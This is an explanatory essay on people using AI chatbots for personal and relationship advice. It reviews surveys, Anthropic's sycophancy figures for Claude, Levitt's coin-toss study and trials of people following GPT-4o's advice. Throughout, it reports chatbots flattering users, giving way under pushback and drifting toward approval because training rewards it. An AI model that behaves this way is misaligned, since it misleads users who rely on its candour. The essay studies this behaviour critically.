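In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) looked more closely at the 27 per cent of adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes. Of these, 38 per cent had sought personal advice from it in the previous six months. At some point, 39 per cent had used it to explore career or education, and 31 per cent family matters. This means about one adult in ten has talked to a chatbot about career or education, and the true figure must be higher, because the pollsters did not ask the other 73 per cent these questions.

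Young adults are the heaviest users of chatbots but are rather pessimistic about them. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 49 per cent of adults under 30 think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 23 per cent think the opposite. Chatbots may appeal partly because no other person is listening. In another YouGov survey, 23 per cent of adults under 30 had told a chatbot about a problem or secret that they had told no one else. One respondent quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) wrote, "It feels easier to ask questions without feeling judged."

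### How an answer goes wrong

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his girlfriend gets angry whenever he visits his brother, and asks whether she is controlling. He doesn't mention that he goes four evenings a week and has twice forgotten to collect their daughter. A friend who knew the couple might bring up the daughter, but the chatbot has only his account, which makes the girlfriend sound controlling.

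A good adviser would ask how often he goes. Suppose the chatbot asks this and adds that she may have her reasons. He replies that the chatbot is taking her side, and describes three more arguments in which he says she was unreasonable. The chatbot now has much more detail but still only his account, so the case against her is barely stronger. If it now agrees that she is controlling, it has given in to pressure. If he had instead revealed that she locks him out of the house, it would have been right to change its answer. These two changes can look much the same in a transcript, which makes it hard to measure sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of challenging a doubtful view.

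Training helps explain why agreement tends to win. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, and then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Suppose raters choose a comforting answer over a candid one 60 per cent of the time, or at odds of 3 to 2. In the standard version of the method, the best-scoring chatbot's odds of giving the comforting answer are its old odds multiplied by 3/2 raised to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at the start, the odds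 become about 58 to 1. The raters' 60 per cent preference thus leads the chatbot to give the comforting answer about 98 per cent of the time.

Real training rarely reaches that optimum, and companies add other signals, some of them meant to discourage flattery, but training does push models in that direction. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research that traces sycophancy in models such as GPT-4 to raters who favour answers that match their own views. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people so heavily. The company later explained that it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

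Chatbots have faults besides agreeing with users. OpenAI's model behaviour team reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice and, in Faisal's account of the leaked findings, warned that it could escalate a user's emotions and start analysing before it had enough context. ChatGPT also replied confidently when nobody could know the answer, for example when a user asked "Will he love me again?" Even the researchers who followed thousands of couples could barely make that kind of forecast, and a chatbot that has read one partner's messages has very little information.

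### Anthropic's study of its own chatbot

Anthropic is the only large developer to have published detailed figures on how often its chatbot gives sycophantic advice. About three-quarters of the conversations in which people sought guidance from Claude were about health and wellness (27 per cent), careers (26), relationships (12) or personal finance (11). Anthropic used a second classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. The classifier detected sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations overall, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The spirituality figure is hard to interpret because a classifier may have difficulty distinguishing flattery from respect for someone's faith.

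Conversations about relationships made up about a third of all the sycophantic conversations but only an eighth of the total. The rate of sycophancy across all other topics works out at about 7 per cent. People asking about a job seem to be in much less danger of empty agreement than people asking about a partner. In the worst cases, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, or helped a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

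Anthropic attributes the higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to pushback. People disputed Claude's answer in 21 per cent of these conversations, against an average of 15 per cent in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of those without. But pushback explains little of the gap. If it were all that mattered, the sycophancy rate in relationship conversations would be about 11 per cent, not 25. Something else about relationship questions must account for most of the difference. The obvious candidate is that Claude hears only one side of the story, since a question about a career change usually doesn't involve an absent partner.

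Anthropic used these patterns to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers wrote artificial relationship conversations in which the user criticised Claude's first assessment or supplied a flood of one-sided detail. Claude produced two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. The researchers then tested the new models on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new models had to continue from the middle as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a demanding test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

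In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and the rate fell in other areas too. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts themselves were not clingy, but that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

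The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the new material, so it cannot tell how much the material contributed. Other subjects improved too, which a general change in the model could explain just as well. The choice of test conversations may also exaggerate the improvement. If some were included because Opus 4.6 had failed on them, that model would look worse than it normally is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the classifying, and staff checked only a small subset by hand. An outside grader with a different idea of fairness might have produced different rates.

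### Chatbots against human judges

Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 leading models with human respondents in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). When asked about people's conduct, the models endorsed what the user had done 49 per cent more often than the humans did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where voters had blamed the poster, and the models still sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

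That is far above Anthropic's 9 per cent, but the two rates measure different things. Anthropic looked at whatever people happened to ask, and the person asking is often right and should be told so. Cheng and colleagues chose cases where agreement was suspect. They also compared the chatbots with harsh judges, strangers on a forum who have nothing to lose by condemning somebody and who, like the chatbots, have read only one side. The chatbots might look less unusual if compared with friends, who have a relationship to protect.

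The experiments matter more because they measured how agreement affects people. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, the researchers randomly assigned people to a validating AI response or one more willing to challenge them. Some imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum, while others talked with the chatbot about a real conflict of their own. After a single exchange, those who received validation were more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

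Being less willing to make amends isn't always harmful, since a person who is in the right may have nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not what they did. But participants who received the validating answers rated them as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Training on approval rewards these reactions, and a company that relied on its users' ratings would have a hard time noticing the problem.

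### Where the advice is good

None of this shows that people would get better advice elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum for people trying to build self-discipline, and compared the top-voted reply and another highly rated one with answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters had experience giving everyday advice as teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors or human-resources staff, and they didn't know who or what had written each answer. They ranked both models' answers above the best human reply. The gap grew when they judged long-term benefit, whereas one would expect it to shrink if they had preferred the models' answers only for their charm.

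GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 on nearly every measure, including warmth, though raters found its replies slightly more sycophantic. AI editing also made the human replies competitive. The researchers asked 148 undergraduates what kind of AI they would want to talk to about a personal problem, and many preferred one that behaved like a friend or an ordinary chatbot to one that behaved like a coach.

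The result is good evidence about a narrow kind of question. Someone who wants to stop scrolling and start studying already knows the goal, which makes the problem fairly tame in Roberts's sense. No one else is involved who could be wronged by a one-sided account. The researchers had also removed posts about acute distress, and each answer was a single reply, so users could not push back. The question of whether to leave a marriage differs on nearly all these points.

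For many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is also much worse than a popular Reddit reply. Anthropic found that some users told Claude they had come to it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. High-stakes conversations with Claude included questions about immigration routes, infant care, medicine doses and credit card debt. Health surveys show something similar. *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (The Star, 2026) reports that younger and lower-income adults were more likely to say they had used AI because they couldn't afford a provider or had trouble getting care. Much of what these people need is factual information. A person without a lawyer benefits from learning which visa to apply for, even if the chatbot would be a poor judge of whether they should emigrate.

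Only 22 per cent of people in the guidance conversations mentioned having sought other support, such as family, friends, professionals or websites. Others may have sought it without saying so. But if a chatbot is the only adviser, nobody else can supply the missing side of the story. A study by the UK AI Security Institute found that people are very likely to adopt an AI's suggestions.

### What the companies say a good answer is

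Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has expressed mixed feelings about this reliance. In May 2025 he said that older people used ChatGPT in place of Google, while people in their twenties and thirties used it as a life adviser, and that some young users didn't really make life decisions without asking it. In July he said that some young people tell it everything and do whatever it says, which "feels really bad to me". In August he wrote that he could imagine many people trusting ChatGPT with their most important decisions, and that this could be great but made him "uneasy".

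That same month, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT should not give an answer when someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend. It should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. Roberts might point out that weighing pros and cons is what Darwin did in his list.

The rule suits a person torn between two tolerable futures, but it serves some others badly. If a woman says her partner hits her, a decent friend would tell her to get somewhere safe rather than help her weigh pros and cons. Even in ordinary cases, declining to give a verdict doesn't make an answer neutral, because a chatbot can lead someone to a conclusion through the questions it asks.

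In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI wrote that the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them or agree with them all the time. The assistant may acknowledge why somebody holds a view, but it should not change its position solely to agree. By that standard, the chatbot in the example could sympathise with the man about the arguments but would still have to keep defending the girlfriend's side.

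In its equivalent document, Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It also treats deliberately vague answers, given to placate someone or avoid controversy, as a failure of honesty. Together these principles allow more than OpenAI's breakup rule seems to. If the man admitted to the four evenings a week and the forgotten daughter, Claude could tell him that he appears to be at fault and let him decide what to do about it. That seems the better policy, provided Claude also reminds him plainly that its opinion rests on his account.

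Under the constitution, Claude should also consider a user's long-term flourishing and their immediate wishes. Roberts would approve of the aim, but it is difficult to train for, because users rate an answer within seconds and don't tell Anthropic ten years later how their marriage turned out. Anthropic concedes that honesty and autonomy are more nuanced than sycophancy, and it has only begun to monitor them in the reports it publishes with new models.

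### The psychologists' objection

In November 2025 the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, issued a health advisory warning people not to use general chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for care from a qualified mental health professional. It did so partly because few of these products have been through proper trials and regulation has not kept up with them. It was also concerned that a chatbot built to be agreeable can reinforce harmful beliefs, and that vulnerable users may become dependent on it or reveal more than they realise to a company not bound by a therapist's duty of confidentiality.

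The advisory is about mental health care, but its objections to agreeableness and dependence also apply quite well to life decisions such as choosing between two job offers. Its objection about missing trials applies less well, because advice from family is not tested in trials either. The two kinds of help are also hard to separate in practice. A person who asks whether to leave a marriage may be depressed, and the depression may be making the marriage look hopeless. A clinician would check for that before discussing the marriage. OpenAI told The New York Times that it is working with mental-health experts on a test of how new versions of ChatGPT respond to difficult questions about relationships, but Faisal notes that it did not say when the test would be ready.

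## What happens to people who follow outside advice

Even a thorough test of ChatGPT's answers would not show what happens to the people who act on them. One relevant experiment did not involve AI. In January 2013 Steven Levitt, a University of Chicago economist and co-author of *Freakonomics*, opened a website where undecided people could choose a question, such as whether to quit their job, and toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant not making it for at least two months. The coin gave a verdict but did not do an adviser's other three jobs, which are to provide facts, make forecasts and ask questions.

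### What a coin toss did for the undecided

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) analysed 22,511 usable coin tosses and surveyed participants two and six months later. Many had followed the result. At two months, people who got heads, which meant making the change, were 24.9 percentage points more likely to report a change than those who got tails. The difference was only 11.1 points for questions that independent raters considered important, such as whether to quit a job, break up or have a child. Participants were poor at predicting their own behaviour. Of those who had said they would certainly make the change, about 80 per cent did so after heads and fewer than half after tails.

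Levitt could not simply compare people who changed with people who didn't, because the two groups differ in other ways. Those who made changes were younger, for example, and less likely to be married. The coin gets round this, since only chance determines who gets heads. Imagine 100 people who got heads and 100 who got tails, all wondering whether to quit their jobs. In the heads group 45 quit, and in the tails group 35 do. Six months later the heads group has an average happiness of 7.1 and the tails group 6.9. The coin changed what ten people in every hundred did, so those ten must account for the whole gap. A gap of 0.2 across 100 people is 20 points in total, or 2 points for each of the ten:

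gain from changing = (7.1 − 6.9) ÷ (0.45 − 0.35) = 2

This works only if the toss affected happiness solely by changing what people did. The table gives Levitt's real results, with standard errors in brackets.

| Questions | Extra changes after heads, at six months | Gain in happiness from changing, at two months | Gain in happiness from changing, at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.1 points | 0.04 (0.14) | 0.48 (0.21) |
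| Important | 11.2 points | 0.55 (0.50) | 2.15 (0.65) |
| Less important | 29.5 points | −0.07 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.19) |

Levitt describes the happiness scale as seven points in some places and ten in others, but it must be ten because some average scores are above 7. Levitt's 2016 draft of *Heads or Tails* also gives it as 1 to 10. A gain of 2.15 points on that scale is large, though with the margin of error it could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.4.

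The results for single questions are much less reliable. The estimated gain from quitting a job is 5.2 points, more than half the scale, which is hard to believe. The coin changed only about 7 in 100 of those decisions, and the estimate divides by that small share, which magnifies any chance differences in happiness scores. The estimate for having a child is a loss of 0.45 points, but the true figure could plausibly be anything from a loss of three points to a gain of two.

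If undecided people weighed their options well, changing and staying put should turn out about equally good on average. Changing turned out better, so Levitt suspects that people are too cautious about big decisions. In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release from his publisher, he advises anyone who can't decide to "choose the action that represents a change".

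These volunteers are a narrow basis for broad conclusions. They were mostly young, male, highly educated followers of Freakonomics who liked the idea of letting a coin settle something important. Many never answered the later survey. Reports from friends suggest that people who had obeyed the coin were about 7 percentage points more likely to answer at six months, and Levitt estimates that this could account for a quarter or more of the coin's apparent effect on important decisions. The happiness result would be less reliable still if happy people who got heads and unhappy people who got tails were especially likely to reply, but he found no sign of this. However, being told to stay in a job for another two months might itself make someone miserable, and Levitt's formula would wrongly count that as a benefit of quitting. He also measured only happiness, which leaves out much of flourishing,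 and measured it only for the people who tossed the coin, not for the boyfriends and girlfriends they left.

The experiment gives little support to handing decisions over. Any gain came from making a change, and people who stayed put because the coin landed tails seem to have been worse off for following it. But the result also raises a problem for OpenAI's policy that ChatGPT should help users think through a breakup without giving an answer. Someone who can't decide and gets no answer will often stay where they are, and for people like Levitt's volunteers, that may have been the worse option.

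### Advice from GPT-4o

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied what people do after talking to a chatbot (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, now an old model. In eight versions, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers varied whether their instructions to the chatbot stressed safety, whether they asked it for concrete advice, and whether they gave it personal information about the participant. People in the control group talked about a hobby or interest.

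Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. Among everyone who had talked about health, 73 per cent said they had followed the advice, compared with 70.5 per cent for relationships and 64.8 per cent for careers. The researchers also had GPT-4o grade the advice by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. More than 60 per cent said they had followed even the high-stakes advice.

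These percentages may include people who would have done the same thing without advice, such as someone who was already about to update their CV when GPT-4o suggested it. On important questions, 56.1 per cent of Levitt's volunteers followed the coin toss, but 50 per cent would have done so by chance. The institute's trial didn't compare GPT-4o's advice with a person's advice or with no advice, so the 75.6 per cent figure doesn't show how much GPT-4o changed people's behaviour. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and most had raised fairly low-stakes problems. The figure for high-stakes advice is still concerning, because people would ideally be more selective about the advice they follow when the stakes are higher.

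When GPT-4o had participants' demographic details and questionnaire answers, the rate at which they followed its advice was 77.7 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent without this personalisation. The researchers assigned personalisation at random, so it probably caused the increase. They think a commercial chatbot that remembers hundreds of conversations could have a larger effect.

People who got advice about a problem had no lasting gain in well-being over people who talked about hobbies. They felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately afterwards, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed advice may have been more motivated to begin with.

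This is weaker evidence against AI advice than it sounds. Levitt found a clear gain in happiness six months after an important change, but not after two. A follow-up at three weeks would probably have missed a benefit like that, even if GPT-4o had persuaded someone to choose the right career. It would also have missed most of the harm from a bad choice. The trial is more reassuring about immediate harm, because symptoms of anxiety or depression clearly worsened for about the same share of people in every group. But the researchers had added a filter that made GPT-4o redo potentially harmful replies, although this happened for only about 0.09 per cent of replies. The trial also didn't include the long, repeated conversations that have caused the most concern.

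### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study in which 992 participants completed five days of conversations with a chatbot. They spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing a set topic about their relationships, such as their boundaries with someone. One group's chatbot kept no information between sessions, a second group's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

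People in all three groups became a little more willing to accept and act on the chatbot's suggestions as the days went by. Both personalised groups started out less willing than the group without personalisation, the opposite of what one would expect from the British trial. The likely cause is the instructions on how to personalise, which both of these chatbots received. The summaries can't be the cause, because there was nothing to summarise on the first day. The two trials also measured different things. Akbulut and colleagues asked about willingness straight after each conversation, while Luettgau and colleagues asked weeks later what people had done.

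More worryingly, participants in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice after the five days. In the third group, whose chatbot used the questionnaire, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from survey answers seems more like a machine, and so is less likely to take a friend's place. That explanation is reasonable, but it is a guess. All the participants talked to a chatbot, so the study cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of spending a week thinking about difficult relationships. People who feel less comfortable asking a friend for advice may also still ask.

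### When people hand over the decision

Researchers arranged the conversations in both trials, but in *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to less accurate beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that go against their values. Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked, gives the example of a person deciding whether to quit their job. Claude might mislead them about which other roles would suit them, get them to care more about title and pay than about the creative work they actually value, or write a cover letter that misses what motivates them, which they send unchanged.

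The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly counted conversations with the potential for such harm. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation's potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. When the rating was moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
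|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in 8 to 10 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, depending on which published figure one uses, but in less than 1 per cent of those about education and career. Anthropic found a similar gap between relationships and other subjects when it measured sycophancy. The figure for education and career may understate the risk in career decisions, because it also includes conversations that involve no life decision, such as a student asking for help with an essay.

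The ratings are rough. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The signs of actual harm probably understate it, since a user's regret would show up only if they returned to the same conversation and mentioned it.

Some people repeatedly asked Claude what to say to someone they were attracted to. Claude gave them the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them, sometimes for more than a hundred exchanges. Other users sent former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. "It wasn't me," some wrote. Regret doesn't prove that a message was wrong, since an honest breakup message can hurt the sender too, but these people were complaining that the words weren't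 theirs. They had asked Claude for a script without being pushed to.

Users who rated these conversations gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when the potential was moderate or severe. They did so less often than usual when they appeared to have acted against their values or taken on judgments that weren't theirs. Ratings stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them. Few users rate conversations, and those who do may not be typical.

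### Does taking advice weaken judgment?

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2014), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people could lose practical moral judgment over time if technology removes the occasions to practise it. She calls this moral deskilling and compares it to what happened to machinists and artisans, whose skills lost their economic value when factories automated.

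Vallor argues that people need moral skills, such as knowing when to be frank with a friend, before they can become wise or develop a good character. They acquire these skills through habit, and new technologies change habits, as she explains in the Tech Ethics Lab's podcast episode "Virtue Ethics and Technomoral Futures". If a technology takes over the situations in which people would have practised, she argues, they will be less skilled and eventually less wise. She thinks that the same technologies could also build moral skill but that market and cultural forces are not pushing them that way.

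Her examples were automated weapons, new media and social robots, but the argument also applies to chatbots. A woman who has a chatbot write every difficult message to her sister gets less practice at working out what her sister needs to hear. The argument applies better to small, repeated decisions like this than to large ones, because hardly anyone marries often enough to become good at choosing a spouse. People mostly develop the judgment they bring to that choice in ordinary friendships and quarrels. Asking an AI about one job offer is therefore unlikely to weaken their judgment, but they might lose some of it if they ask about every quarrel.

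The evidence supports parts of this. Sharma and colleagues show that some people do hand over the practice to a chatbot, including the choice of emojis. The ratings also fit Vallor's point about the market, since users rate a chatbot highly for taking over and companies want satisfied users. But the evidence does not establish that anyone's skill declines as a result, because none of these studies measured how well people handle a dispute without help before and after months of AI advice. Akbulut and colleagues did ask about self-efficacy, people's confidence in their own ability to cope, and found that personalisation made no difference to it, but they only compared one chatbot with another.

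Sharma and colleagues also point out that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, as when a sailor with GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. They make an exception for skills that people need to see their situation accurately, recognise what matters to them and act on it. Those are very close to the skills Vallor has in mind, so the GPS example doesn't count against her view.

People can exercise judgment when they take advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) in which people were much less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons, so they were evidently still assessing it. Some people also learn how to advise others by taking advice themselves.

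An adviser that asks questions might train judgment better than one that gives verdicts. If the chatbot asked the woman what her sister could be upset about, and let her write the message, she would be practising the skill that Vallor fears she will lose. Vallor is open to this possibility, and a notice for one of her lectures at the University of Oslo asks which uses of AI "could amplify and sustain our own moral intelligence". But neither this idea nor her fear has been tested in this setting. Luettgau and colleagues varied how concrete GPT-4o's advice was, which made no clear difference to whether people followed it, but they did not compare advice with questions. A person who can always rely on a chatbot to ask the right question may also never learn to ask it herself.

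Levitt's study had the longest follow-up of any of these, six months, which is too short to see a character change. A proper test would give some people an adviser that tells them what to decide, others an adviser that only asks questions, and a third group no adviser. After a year or more, each participant would handle a real disagreement without help, and the researchers would ask the other person involved how it went.
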